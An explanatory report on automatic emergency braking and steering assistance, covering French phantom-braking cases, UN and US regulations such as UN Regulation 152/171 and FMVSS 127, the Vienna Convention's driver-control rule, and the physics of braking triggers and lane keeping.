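# Transparency and driver control in automated braking, steering and speed assistance

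## What driver-assistance systems do and who is responsible for driving

Driver-assistance systems brake, steer, limit speed or warn while a human driver stays responsible for driving. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes by itself when it calculates that a collision is imminent. EU law has required it on all new vehicles since July 2024. Other systems keep the vehicle in its lane, maintain a distance from the traffic ahead, or make the accelerator pedal harder to press at the speed limit. Each system acts on an estimate of what is happening on the road, and the driver usually feels the result without seeing that estimate.

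In April 2025 Joanna Peyrache was driving her Peugeot 208 on the A40 motorway near Lyon when it braked to a standstill and the car behind ran into it. By her account in The Connexion's *‘120km/h to zero in seconds’*, she was driving at about 120 km/h on a clear day without rain, with no car ahead or alongside. *Rupture d'égalité relatif au mode de preuve des freinages fantômes*, a written question by the French member of parliament Romain Daubié, describes the same crash but puts the speed at 130 km/h. Peyrache recalled losing speed over three seconds. If that was the whole stop from 120 km/h, the car slowed at about 11 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres usually manage on dry asphalt, so the three-second figure is probably an impression.

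Nobody has established why the car braked. The police asked for a technical examination, but the prosecutor's office found it too expensive and both insurers declined to pay for one, according to The Connexion's *Reports of ‘phantom braking’ by cars on French roads raise safety concerns*. Peyrache blames the emergency braking system, based on what she felt and saw. Stellantis, which makes Peugeots, replied in general terms that emergency braking activates when a driver fails to see a hazard and works solely for that purpose. More than 600 other drivers then answered Peyrache's appeal with their own accounts. They are not a random sample, but their response was enough to involve the government. In *Signalements freinages intempestifs*, France's Ministère de la Transition écologique invites drivers to report unexplained braking to its vehicle market-surveillance service, which is investigating.

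### From sensor to brake

In *« Freinages fantômes »*, the French motoring site Caradisiac explains that emergency braking systems scan the road with cameras and radar, and that the on-board computer takes over the brakes when it calculates that an impact is imminent. The full process has five steps, and steering assistance follows much the same ones.

1. Sensors collect raw data. A camera delivers images. A radar sends out radio waves and measures the echo, which gives distance and closing speed directly.
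2. Software picks objects out of the data and classifies them as a car, a pedestrian, a lane marking or something of no importance.
3. Software projects the paths of those objects, and of the vehicle itself, a few seconds ahead.
4. A decision rule compares the projection with a limit, such as a minimum time to collision (the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing).
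5. If the projection crosses the limit, a control unit sends a command to the brakes or the steering.

Manufacturers seldom publish which of these steps use neural networks, which are programs that engineers train on many labelled examples instead of writing out the rules. Usually a network does the second step, at least for camera images, and the fourth step applies a fixed threshold. The third step often uses simple physics, assuming that every object keeps its present speed and direction, though newer systems may use a trained model there too. Some recent combined-assistance systems use one large network to turn camera images into steering and speed commands, so they may have no separate threshold to look up.

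The division between written thresholds and neural networks affects how a system can be tested. An engineer can write down a threshold, and a tester can check whether the car reacts when it reaches that threshold. A network has no such written limit, so the tester has to show it many scenes and count the errors. Even a sensible threshold will trigger hard braking if the network classifies the shadow of a bridge as a solid object.

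*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the UN Economic Commission for Europe's rules for combined assistance, provides an example of a fixed threshold. It defines a risk of imminent collision as a situation in which braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot prevent the collision. For a stationary obstacle, the necessary deceleration is the speed squared divided by twice the distance. At 50 km/h, a car reaches the 5 m/s² limit about 19 metres from the obstacle, which is 1.4 seconds away at constant speed. At 120 km/h, it reaches the limit at 111 metres, or 3.3 seconds away. The same threshold therefore allows much less warning in town than on a motorway. Emergency braking systems may use a different trigger.

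### Emergency braking and combined assistance

Emergency braking rarely activates, and then only for a second or two. Combined assistance helps with steering and speed continuously while the driver leaves it on and supervises it. UN rules call this kind of combined assistance a driver control assistance system (DCAS).

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), relied on this difference in a now-closed inquiry into Tesla cars. According to The Brake Report's *NHTSA closes Tesla phantom braking probe*, the complaints were mainly about braking commanded by cruise control and by Tesla's combined assistance systems, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. NHTSA distinguished these systems from emergency braking, which keeps monitoring no matter which assistance is on and gives audible and visible warnings when it intervenes.

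Drivers can find it hard to tell which assistance system has acted. VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11560404* reproduces the report of a Tesla Model 3 driver whose car braked hard at about 75 mph on an empty, sunny road. The site groups the complaint under automatic emergency braking, but the driver stopped using cruise control afterwards. The driver could only guess that the camera had mistaken a mirage for an obstacle.

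The engineering society SAE International publishes a scale of driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. The scale classifies sustained control, so a car with only momentary emergency braking remains at Level 0. Sustained help with either steering or speed is Level 1, and help with both is Level 2. UNECE places combined assistance at Level 2. Level 3 is the lowest level at which the driver may disengage from driving while the system is in control. At Level 2 and below, under the UNECE regulation, "there is no transfer in the driver's responsibility for control of the vehicle".

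That sentence is a premise for approving vehicles. UNECE adds that the regulation sets no requirements for drivers, so who pays for a crash or stands trial after one depends on national law. In one of the French cases, a court convicted a woman of involuntary manslaughter after a friend travelling with her died in a motorway crash that she blames on phantom braking. In The Connexion's *Drivers in France bring legal case over ‘phantom braking’*, another driver reports that her insurer held her responsible when her Ford stopped abruptly and veered towards a barrier. But Peyrache's insurer considered only that another car had hit hers, and the other driver's insurer had to pay.

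### False and missed activations

A false activation, which drivers and the press call phantom braking, occurs when the system intervenes without a threat of collision. A missed activation occurs when a collision does threaten and the system intervenes too late or not at all. According to Tesla's owner's manuals for the Model 3 and Model Y, as quoted in the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, various factors can cause "either no braking or inappropriate or untimely braking".

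Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other, as an example with a single threshold shows. Suppose a car travels at 72 km/h, or 20 metres per second, towards a stationary car, and its emergency braking acts when the time to collision falls to 1.3 seconds. The car then has 26 metres left. On a dry road, with a deceleration of 8 m/s², it needs 25 metres and stops just in time. Another driver, travelling at the same speed, has seen the stationary car and changes lane when 30 metres remain. The system does not brake, because the time to collision never falls to 1.3 seconds.

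On a wet road the same tyres may allow a deceleration of only 5 m/s². The car then needs 40 metres to stop, and if the system waits until 26 metres remain, the car hits the obstacle at about 43 km/h. The manufacturer can prevent this by raising the threshold to 2 seconds, so that braking starts at 40 metres. But a driver who was going to change lane at 30 metres then gets unnecessary full braking, perhaps with a truck close behind.

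No single value works for both drivers, so the system would need more information, either about how much grip the road offers or about whether the driver is about to steer. The same trade-off arises earlier, when the system detects objects. If the software requires more certainty that a dark patch is a solid object, the car will stop for fewer shadows but will also react later, or not at all, to a pedestrian in dark clothes. Moving the threshold cannot reduce both errors together, but better sensors and better detection can.

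The example also shows a problem with the definitions. They depend on whether a collision threatened, which in turn depends on what the driver would have done next, and the record of a drive does not always show that. This makes errors in real traffic hard to count, but even many testimonies cannot replace a count.

### What the driver can change

Drivers have three kinds of control over these systems, and people who write about them often run the three together.

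Settings are choices the driver makes in advance, such as the maximum speed in combined assistance. In many cars, the driver can also make emergency braking less sensitive through a dashboard menu. The Connexion suggests that worried owners do this until a mechanic has looked at the car.

In an override, the driver's input takes priority over one intervention while the system stays on. UNECE defines an override of combined assistance as any action by which the driver temporarily intervenes through the brake, transmission, accelerator or steering. The Tesla driver on the empty road overrode the system by using the accelerator "swiftly and firmly" and avoided a crash.

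A deactivated system stays off until someone switches it on again or restarts the vehicle. One of the eleven French drivers who filed a complaint in 2026 told The Connexion that she has to disable emergency braking every time she uses her Dacia Sandero. The 2024 US standard for emergency braking, FMVSS 127, prohibits an off switch in most cases.

The French ministry's reporting form *Signalements freinages intempestifs*, hosted on Démarches simplifiées, distinguishes overriding the assistance from deactivating it. Drivers who managed to act can tick whether they used the accelerator, the brake pedal or the steering wheel, or switched the assistance off. This is the right level of detail, because a driver may be able to override a system with the steering wheel but not with the accelerator.

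A system can also be on without assisting the driver. UNECE divides the "on" state of combined assistance into active and stand-by. In stand-by, the system sends no commands, either because it is ready but not yet assisting or because it has detected conditions outside its system boundaries, the limits within which the manufacturer designed it to work. Assistance can therefore stop mid-journey without any action by the driver.

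### Who gets to know what

Information about a system goes to three audiences, and it differs a good deal between them.

Drivers get their information about the system from the owner's manual and the dashboard. *Phantom braking in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2021), a report from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, compared the manuals of eight car models from 2019 onwards. The manuals mentioned unexpected braking and the limits of automatic emergency braking, but used different names and descriptions interchangeably. UNECE requires manufacturers of combined assistance systems to supply educational material, but concedes that neither the regulation nor the approval authority can guarantee that drivers read and understand it.

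The regulator sees more of the design because the same regulation requires the manufacturer to hand over documents that give access to the system's basic design and show how it connects to the vehicle's other systems. These documents do not explain individual events on the road.

A crash investigator needs the vehicle's stored data for that, if any exists. Daubié told the French government that manufacturers usually make this data readable only with their own tools, so an owner, an independent garage or an insurer needs the manufacturer's consent or a court-ordered examination to read it. He was arguing for a change in the law and cited no survey of manufacturers in his question. But his claim is consistent with Peyrache's case, in which no one got any further after the prosecutor refused the examination. Even with access, an investigator may find no useful data. The owner of a new Cupra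 Formentor that twice stopped completely on a motorway told The Connexion that its system contained no fault data and no recorded event.

### Type approval and self-certification

The EU and the other countries that apply UN vehicle regulations use type approval, in which an authority must approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer may sell it. For combined assistance, the manufacturer submits the design documents and a representative vehicle with its application. The authority, or a technical service acting for it, then audits the manufacturer's safety work and tests the vehicle on a track and on public roads. The manufacturer must also monitor the system once customers are using it.

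UNECE uses three phrasings with different force in such rules. "The system shall" marks a requirement that the vehicle must always meet, including in every relevant test. "The system shall aim to" marks one that the system may not meet in some circumstances. "The system shall be designed to" covers matters that are hard to test, so the assessor examines the design instead.

The United States uses self-certification. The manufacturer certifies that a vehicle meets the federal standards, and NHTSA checks afterwards through its own tests and investigations of suspected defects. NHTSA opened its Tesla inquiry in February 2022, when the cars were already on the road, and by May it knew of more than 750 incidents, according to Automotive Fleet. The practical difference from type approval is what the authority has seen before a car is sold. Type approval still does not remove the need for later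 checks, as the French market-surveillance inquiry concerns cars that had all been approved.

### The Vienna Convention

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a treaty about drivers, underlies the vehicle rules. Article 8, paragraph 5, requires every driver to be able to control the vehicle at all times. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic* (2013), carmakers and officials were debating by 2013 whether a car that brakes or steers by itself was compatible with this requirement, and the carmakers' international organisation, OICA, proposed new wording.

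Belgium, Germany, France, Italy and Austria then proposed an amendment, which the UN Secretary-General circulated on 23 September 2014. Tractatenblad, the Dutch treaty series, prints the English text in *Verdrag inzake het wegverkeer*. Under the new paragraph 5bis, a system that influences how a vehicle drives satisfies the driver-control rule if it meets the international rules for the construction, fitting and use of vehicle equipment, which in practice are the UN vehicle regulations. A system that does not meet them still satisfies the rule "when such systems can be overridden or switched off by the driver". The amendment took effect on 23 March 2016, according to International Diplomat's *UNECE paves the way for automated driving by updating UN international convention*.

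The treaty accepts an assistance system if it meets the UN regulations, or if the driver can override it or switch it off. A system that does not meet the regulations can therefore qualify without an off switch, as long as the driver can override it. For a system that meets them, the treaty requires neither an override nor an off switch, so any right to intervene has to come from the regulation in question. Regulation No 171 provides this right for combined assistance, which must work "without limiting the driver's ability to intervene at any given time".

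The treaty also does not apply everywhere. The United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic* status page lists 91 parties, one of which, Norway, has declared that it is not bound by Article 8, paragraph 5. The United States is not on the list, so whether an American driver can override a system or switch it off depends on US standards and on what the manufacturer chose to build.

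## What an emergency braking system assumes before it brakes

An emergency braking system has to brake early enough to prevent a collision but late enough to give the driver a chance to avoid it first. Sensors supply the distance to the object, the closing speed and the car's own speed. Engineers built in most of the other inputs as assumptions, the most important being how quickly the tyres can slow the car on the road surface.

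### The last moment to brake

The calculation usually starts with time to collision, which is the time left before impact if nobody changes speed. It does not show whether the car can still stop. *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020), which covers emergency braking in cars and vans, also uses this measure.

To find the last moment to brake, the software needs the stopping distance. A car travelling at speed v and slowing at a constant rate a stops in a distance of v²/(2a). If the object ahead is stationary, the last moment to brake comes when the time to collision falls to v/(2a). Doubling the speed therefore doubles this time and quadruples the stopping distance.

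On a dry road, a car can slow at about 0.9 g, or nine-tenths of the acceleration of gravity. If it is approaching a stationary car at 100 km/h, it must start braking about 44 m away, which is 1.6 seconds before it would hit the car at that speed. On a wet road that allows only 0.5 g, it must start about 79 m away, or 2.8 seconds before impact. If the software assumes a dry road and waits until 44 m remain, the car on the wet road hits the stationary car at about 67 km/h. These figures leave out the time the brakes need to build up pressure.

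The impact speed is v × √(1 − actual deceleration/assumed deceleration). Because of the square root, even a small error about grip can lead to a collision at substantial speed. NHTSA (2024), in its reply to the carmakers' petitions against FMVSS 127, reports figures submitted by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the US carmakers' association, in which road friction falls from about 0.98 at 2 °C to 0.92 at 50 °C. That difference adds only 2.6 m to the stopping distance from 100 km/h, but a car that brakes at the last possible moment for a friction of 0.98 still hits the obstacle at about 25 km/h if the friction is actually 0.92.

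Real brakes also need time to build up pressure. The Alliance assumed that deceleration rises by 3 g per second, so a car reaches 0.9 g after 0.3 seconds. This adds about as much distance as braking 0.15 seconds late, or 4 m at 100 km/h. Detection takes time as well. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches to an Emergency Obstacle* (2021) cites figures by Hamberg, Hendriks and Bijlsma for automatic braking at 120 km/h of 170 milliseconds to sense that braking is necessary and 200 milliseconds for the braking action. The car covers 12 m in those 370 milliseconds.

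The same review describes work by Haus, Sherony and Gabler, who applied theoretical emergency braking systems to data on US pedestrian crashes. Shorter delays and earlier triggers would both have prevented more of the crashes. Since the data contained only crashes, the calculation could not show how often a system with an earlier trigger would brake for a pedestrian who was never in danger.

### The last moment to steer

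A driver can also avoid an obstacle by steering around it. Moving 1.8 m sideways, roughly the width of a car, at a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s² takes √(2 × 1.8/5), or about 0.85 seconds, regardless of the car's speed. The full manoeuvre takes longer, because this calculation leaves out turning the wheel and straightening up again, and the manoeuvre requires free space beside the obstacle.

The last moment to brake does depend on speed, as these figures for a stationary obstacle show. They again leave out brake build-up.

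| Speed | Dry road, 0.9 g | Wet road, 0.5 g |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4 m, 0.5 s | 7 m, 0.8 s |
| 50 km/h | 11 m, 0.8 s | 20 m, 1.4 s |
| 80 km/h | 28 m, 1.3 s | 50 m, 2.3 s |
| 100 km/h | 44 m, 1.6 s | 79 m, 2.8 s |
| 130 km/h | 74 m, 2.0 s | 133 m, 3.7 s |

Up to about 54 km/h on a dry road, the system can still stop the car if it waits until the driver has no time left to steer clear. At higher speeds it has to brake earlier. At 100 km/h it has to brake 1.6 seconds before impact, although the driver could still steer clear for another 0.7 seconds. On a wet road, those 0.7 seconds grow to about two. The brakes may therefore come on before a driver who is planning to change lane has started to steer.

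If the system waits for the driver and brakes only 0.85 seconds before impact, a car travelling at 100 km/h on a dry road still hits the obstacle at about 68 km/h. Mistaking the wet road for a dry one leads to almost exactly the same impact speed.

### Why the system waits for the driver

Engineers partly accept this drawback because drivers resolve most conflicts themselves. Under FMVSS 127, as described in NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), the system applies the brakes if the driver has not, or adds force if the driver is braking too gently. Under the United Nations regulation, the system likewise brakes when the driver does not respond to a warning, and false braking should not be so common that drivers are tempted to switch the system off.

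*Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (2025), a study of cars that exchange data by radio, sets several conditions for emergency braking:

- the software predicts a frontal crash;
- the driver has not reacted in due time;
- the time to collision is below a threshold;
- the distance to the crash has shrunk to the stopping distance;
- the car is not accelerating by more than a set amount;
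- no time remains to evade.

According to the study, the system waits until the last moment to brake, and applies the condition about evading, to reduce false activations. The check on acceleration is a crude test of the driver's intent, since a driver pressing the accelerator may be overtaking.

A fixed cap on the time to collision serves a similar purpose. *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025) uses 2 seconds as an example, arguing that the earlier the car brakes, the more likely it is that the situation would have changed anyway. With full braking on a dry road, a 2-second cap delays braking only above about 127 km/h, but at 0.5 g this threshold falls to 71 km/h. So at 100 km/h, even a system that knew the road was wet would start braking at 56 m instead of 79 m and hit the stationary car at about 54 km/h.

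Many designs brake in stages, because gentle braking does less harm if the prediction is wrong. *Implementing an Autonomous Emergency Braking with Simulink using two Radar Sensors* (2019) calculates separate stopping times for a warning, two levels of partial braking and full braking, and starts each stage when the time to collision falls below its stopping time. The prototype algorithms in *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (2019) first brake at 4 m/s² when the time to collision is between 1.5 and 0.5 seconds, and use 9 m/s² for emergency braking. If the gentle stage started at 1.5 seconds, it alone would slow a car from 50 km/h to about 18 km/h before impact, but from 100 km/h to only about 75 km/h.

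The strictest designs brake only when a collision can no longer be avoided. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes a system that calculates which combinations of steering, braking and accelerating would still avoid the object, and brakes when none would. This should produce very few false activations if the calculation is right. But by then, braking can only make the collision less severe.

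A system may also be able to brake before a crash is unavoidable without surprising the driver. *Critical Zones for Comfortable Collision Avoidance with a Leading Vehicle* (2023) models the last moment at which a driver can comfortably avoid the vehicle ahead by braking or steering. A driver who intends to avoid the collision should already be doing one or the other by then, so inaction after that point is better evidence that the driver has not noticed the danger. All these values come from prototypes and simulations. They show the range engineers work in, but a buyer cannot assume that a particular car uses any of them.

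### What the car can sense and what it must guess

Grip is the hardest assumption to check. A car can work out how much its tyres are slipping by comparing wheel speed with its own deceleration, but this measures the limit of grip only when the tyres come near it. Steady driving uses a small fraction of the available grip, so wet asphalt is hard to distinguish from dry. Gentle braking shows only a minimum. If a car slows at 4 m/s² without sliding, the road allows at least 0.4 g, which is true of both roads in the example. The anti-lock brakes give a much better measurement, but only during hard braking, after the system has had to decide when to brake.

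Before that, the car has to rely on indirect signs such as wiper use, the outside temperature and camera images of the road. These can suggest rain or ice, but they don't give a reliable value for grip.

If the software has a value for friction, using it is fairly simple. *Development and Simulation-based Testing of a 5G-Connected Intersection AEB System* (2021) gives 2 seconds as the usual fixed threshold and describes a method by Jeon and colleagues that raises it as friction falls. *Intelligent Momentary Assisted Control for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2021) includes both friction and the slope of the road in its braking model. Slope is easier to determine than friction, because the car can compare its accelerometer reading with the change in wheel speed. Slope is also worth including because a car calculated to brake at 0.9 g reaches only about 0.85 g on a 5 per cent descent. If it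 brakes from 100 km/h at the last moment that 0.9 g would allow, it collides at about 24 km/h.

If the software instead mistakes a dry road for a wet one at 100 km/h, it brakes 35 m too early, when many drivers would still be waiting to change lane. This makes dry grip a convenient default, but it means the system can fail to activate on slippery roads, when drivers most need help.

A car can monitor tyre pressure and detect some brake faults, but ordinary sensors do not measure how much water the remaining tread can clear. The US standard does not test the effect of wear. NHTSA calls its procedure "a test of as-new hardware" and would disregard a failure caused by wear during its own testing. Compliance when new therefore does not show how a car will stop on worn tyres.

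Load also changes the result, especially in vans and trucks. A car can estimate its mass from how it responds to engine power, and some have sensors that measure how far the suspension has sunk. The United Nations regulation tests vehicles laden and unladen. In a test at 40 km/h towards a stationary target, a passenger car must avoid contact in both states, but a laden van may hit the target at 10 or 20 km/h, depending on its wheelbase, weight distribution and centre of gravity height. In Land Line's *NHTSA*, Lewie Pugh of the US truckers' association OOIDA contrasts a tanker, in which liquid moves about, with a trailer full of paper towels. He was arguing against applying car technology to trucks, but his example does show that two loads of equal weight can behave differently under braking.

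The behaviour of other road users is even harder to estimate, because no sensor can measure what they will do next. Systems commonly assume that they will keep their present speed, which can be badly wrong. Suppose two cars are travelling at 80 km/h, 12 m apart, and the one in front brakes at 0.5 g. After one second, a calculation that assumes constant speeds gives a time to collision of 1.9 seconds. If the car in front keeps braking and the one behind does not slow down, they will collide in 1.2 seconds. Software can assume constant braking instead, but it will then react too early if the driver ahead releases the brake.

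Pedestrians and cyclists can stop or turn within a short distance. *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* describes algorithms that treat this possibility differently. One waits to intervene until neither the car nor the cyclist can avoid a crash. Another considers only whether the car can, so it relies less on the cyclist to prevent one.

Finally, the system depends on an assumption about the driver's reaction time. If braking cannot completely avoid the collision, and the car can predict it early enough, the United Nations regulation requires a warning at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking. Hamberg and colleagues estimate that a human driver needs about 0.7 seconds to sense the need to brake and respond. With the minimum warning, that leaves about 0.1 seconds before the automatic braking starts, and a distracted driver may well need longer.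 The car can detect the driver's use of the pedals and steering wheel and, with a suitable camera, where the driver is looking, but it cannot detect a decision that the driver has not yet acted on.

### How far the rules fix the trigger

UN Regulation No. 152 sets minimum performance and leaves most of the timing of the braking to the manufacturer. Under its original 2020 text, an unladen passenger car must avoid hitting a stationary car when travelling at up to 42 km/h. If it starts at 50 km/h, it may still hit the stationary car at up to 25 km/h, and if it starts at 60 km/h, at up to 35 km/h. These limits apply on a dry road, defined in the regulation as having a peak braking coefficient of 0.9.

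A car can meet those limits even if it brakes late. At each speed from 42 to 60 km/h, a car that brakes at 0.9 g meets the limit if it starts about 0.6 to 0.7 seconds before impact, or roughly 0.8 seconds allowing for brake build-up. That is just after the driver's last chance to steer clear. The regulation does not present the figures this way, but a system that brakes only once the driver can no longer avoid the collision can still pass.

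The regulation also limits premature braking by requiring that the system be designed to avoid braking "in situations where the driver would not recognise an impending collision". The criterion therefore depends partly on how the driver sees the road, which an approval authority has to assess from the design and a list of scenarios. The regulation sets no required impact speed for wet roads. It requires only that the system not switch itself off or "drastically change the control strategy", and it is unclear from the text whether braking much earlier in the rain would count as such a change.

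For combined assistance, UNECE does define the danger numerically, using the 5 m/s² threshold mentioned earlier. A car travelling at 100 km/h reaches that threshold 77 m from a stationary obstacle. On a dry road, the driver can still brake much harder than this. The wet road in the example allows only 4.9 m/s², so the car can no longer stop in time. A definition based on deceleration is easy to check, but it gives a safety margin only if the road allows harder braking than the threshold.

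FMVSS 127 has no such number. It contains an equipment requirement and separate performance tests. The equipment requirement is that the brakes must come on when a collision is "imminent", at any speed between 10 and 145 km/h for a vehicle ahead and between 10 and 73 km/h for a pedestrian. The Alliance asked NHTSA to define "imminent", arguing that the rule was not objective because it set no performance requirements for the equipment it made mandatory.

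NHTSA refused to define "imminent", saying that Congress had used the word without defining it in the 2021 infrastructure law, that its plain meaning was enough, and that the test conditions made the meaning clear. It also deleted the word from the performance requirement for vehicles ahead, to clarify that the tests check whether the car touches the target, not when the brakes come on. Manufacturers may decide when the brakes should come on, "so long as their determination is not clearly erroneous".

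This leaves manufacturers the most freedom at high speed, because the track tests only go up to 100 km/h. At 145 km/h on a dry road, a car needs 92 m to stop, a distance it would cover in 2.3 seconds without braking. One manufacturer could treat the collision as imminent at that point and another could wait until the driver can no longer steer clear, and no test in the standard would distinguish the two systems. NHTSA gave no example of a clearly erroneous choice. A fixed trigger could prevent manufacturers from using better information about grip or the driver, which is an argument for NHTSA's approach. But someone comparing two compliant cars can't tell from the certification how early each will brake.

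At the speeds it tests, the US standard restricts the choice of when to brake far more than the UN one, because it allows no contact. NHTSA's 2023 proposal set the maximum test speed at 80 km/h when the driver does not brake and 100 km/h when the driver does. To avoid contact from 80 km/h, a car has to begin braking about 1.4 seconds before it would hit, including the time the brakes take to build up force. That is more than half a second before the last moment when the driver could avoid the collision by steering. Toyota objected that no system can predict what the driver of the vehicle ahead intends. Volkswagen made a similar point about pedestrians who change direction to save themselves. Both companies expected more false activations and more rear-end collisions.

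NHTSA called these objections largely speculative because neither company had supplied data on how much more often false activations would occur. The agency had no such data either, and assumed in its own analysis that the rate would stay the same. The arithmetic supports the carmakers' claim that avoiding contact at these speeds requires braking while some drivers could still steer clear. Neither side established how many drivers wait that long to act.

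### The pedestrian behind a parked car

The dispute became most specific over a test in which a pedestrian dummy emerges from behind a parked vehicle on the right. The system cannot trigger early in this test because it has nothing to detect until the dummy appears.

The Alliance calculated how long a system would have to identify the pedestrian and begin braking in a narrow car, 1.57 m wide, whose deceleration built up at 3 g per second to a peak of 0.9 g. At the nominal distances, the system had about 0.35 seconds. At the extreme of the permitted tolerances it had 0.15 seconds, which the Alliance considered too short for any system. The sensing time of 0.17 seconds cited by Hamberg and colleagues would fit within 0.35 seconds but not 0.15.

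The difference came from the tolerances NHTSA had allowed in the vehicles' positions. The parked vehicle was supposed to stand 1 m from the side of the test car. But the test car could be 0.15 m off its intended path, and the parked vehicle could stand another 0.1 m closer, leaving 0.75 m. A pedestrian walking at 5 km/h covers the missing 0.25 m in 0.18 seconds, which accounts for nearly all the lost time.

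NHTSA confirmed the problem and corrected the test in November 2024. For cars up to 2.05 m wide, the near side of the parked vehicle must now be at least 2.2 m from the test car's intended path. This leaves a gap of about 1.4 m for a 1.57 m wide car following that path. For vehicles wider than 2.05 m, the gap must be at least 1.15 m. NHTSA did not accept that the error made the whole standard impracticable, and it kept the maximum test speed.

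The Alliance had also used the 0.35 seconds to argue that a driver behind could not react fast enough to avoid a rear-end collision. This part of the argument is weaker, because 0.35 seconds is how long the system has to detect the pedestrian. How long the driver behind has to react depends mainly on the following distance.

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2025) delayed the correction, which was due to take effect in January 2025. By then, the Alliance had challenged the standard in court. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the court suspended the case in February 2025 while the government reviewed the rule.

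On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for major manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited tests in which current systems performed poorly at high speed and in low light. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* reports that the proposal would also clarify the tolerances for test speeds and add a procedure for checking that the system detects malfunctions. Neither change would define "imminent". But NHTSA is inviting comments on further technical changes, as Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031* notes, so the carmakers can ask again for a definition.

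## What steering assistance assumes about lanes and other traffic

Lane keeping relies on an estimate of where the lane runs, just as emergency braking relies on an estimate of grip. If that estimate is wrong, the car can steer smoothly along a path no driver would choose. A system that also changes lanes must allow for traffic approaching from behind, including vehicles its sensors have not yet detected.

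### Finding the lane

Steering assistance usually gets its main input from a forward-facing camera. Software searches the image for lane markings, works out where they lie on the road surface and fits a curve to each one. Over a short distance, four numbers describe the curve well enough: the distance from the car to the line, the angle between the line and the car's direction of travel, how sharply the line bends, and how quickly the bend tightens. A simple planner then draws a path midway between the two curves, and a controller calculates the steering angle needed to follow it.

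A small error in the estimated direction of the lane grows with distance. At 100 km/h a car covers 28 m in a second, and over that distance an error of one degree puts the planned path almost half a metre off. A car 1.8 m wide in the centre of a 3.5 m lane has only 0.85 m to spare on each side. Averaging over several camera images reduces the effect of an occasional bad reading, but it also delays the response when the lane does shift.

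If a marking is missing, the system may use the edge of the road instead, though grass, snow or a gravel shoulder can obscure it. A map can supply the shape of the road beyond the camera's range if the lanes haven't moved since the survey and the car has correctly identified which lane it is in. Following the vehicle ahead helps in dense traffic, where that vehicle often hides the markings. But if that vehicle takes an exit, the car behind may start to follow it.

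Under UNECE's rules for combined assistance, the manufacturer must tell the approval authority what the system uses besides lane markings. For roads other than highways, the manufacturer answers yes or no to whether the system keeps steering with a single marking, with the road edge, or with substitutes such as parked cars, kerbs and construction barriers. A "yes" does not show how often the system finds the lane correctly, and the regulation sets no maximum error rate. Euro NCAP, a consumer safety-rating programme, defines the lane edge in its protocol for lane-departure tests as the inner side of the marking or the edge of the road.

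### How hard the system may steer

In a bend, a car's lateral (sideways) acceleration is its speed squared divided by the radius of the bend. UNECE normally limits this to 3 m/s² for cars and vans under combined assistance, and to 2.5 m/s² for buses and trucks. A car reaches 3 m/s² in a bend with a radius of 257 m at 100 km/h, or 435 m at 130 km/h. If the bend is tighter than that, the system has to slow the car down.

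The manufacturer may choose a lower limit on lateral acceleration, and the system has to keep the car within its lane only up to that limit. With a limit of 2 m/s², for example, the requirement does not cover bends with a radius below 386 m at 100 km/h. Two approved cars may therefore differ considerably in the bends they can handle at the same speed.

Cars and vans may exceed 3 m/s², for instance to avoid disturbing the traffic flow, if the system displays the situation to the driver, is not warning the driver about inattention, keeps to the speed limit and remains controllable. UNECE also recognises that bad weather, different tyres or a sloping road may prevent the system from reaching the manufacturer's chosen value. The system must not switch off or unreasonably change its control strategy for that reason. On ice, however, the tyres may be unable to provide 3 m/s² regardless of the software.

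A second limit applies to lateral jerk, the rate at which lateral acceleration changes. Averaged over half a second, it may not exceed 5 m/s³, so the system needs about 0.6 seconds to go from straight driving to a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s². This gives the driver some time to correct the system's mistakes. If the car is in the centre of a straight 3.5 m lane and the system wrongly steers to one side as hard as both limits allow, the side of the car reaches the line after about one second. A driver who needs 0.7 seconds to respond, as Hamberg and colleagues estimated for braking, has only 0.3 seconds left to correct the steering.

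UNECE requires a design that stays controllable given the driver's reaction time, but it gives no figure for that time. The manufacturer has to explain to the authority how it meets this requirement, for instance by limiting the steering further or using driver monitoring.

The same limits make lane keeping a poor substitute for emergency steering. Under these limits, moving 1.8 m sideways takes about 1.4 seconds, compared with 0.85 seconds for a driver steering around an obstacle at the 5 m/s² assumed earlier.

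### When the system follows the wrong line

Worn paint, snow or low sun on a wet road can leave too little contrast for the camera to pick out lane markings. The software can detect that it has no reliable line to fit and warn the driver. If the system has reached one of its operating limits and a front tyre starts to cross the marking without any steering input from the driver, UNECE requires the system to keep assisting as far as possible and to give a visual warning together with a sound or vibration. In buses and trucks, a lane departure warning system satisfies the warning requirement.

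A false line is harder to handle, because the software can fit a good curve to it. Tar used to seal cracks runs along the road in strips that shine much like painted lines in low sun. At roadworks, the old markings may remain next to the temporary ones. At a merge or an exit, one line ends or bends away, and a planner that aims for the midpoint between the lines shifts the car's path toward that side. If the gap widens from 3.5 m to 7 m, the midpoint shifts by 1.75 m. A planner that follows only one line can avoid this shift, but it has to pick the right line.

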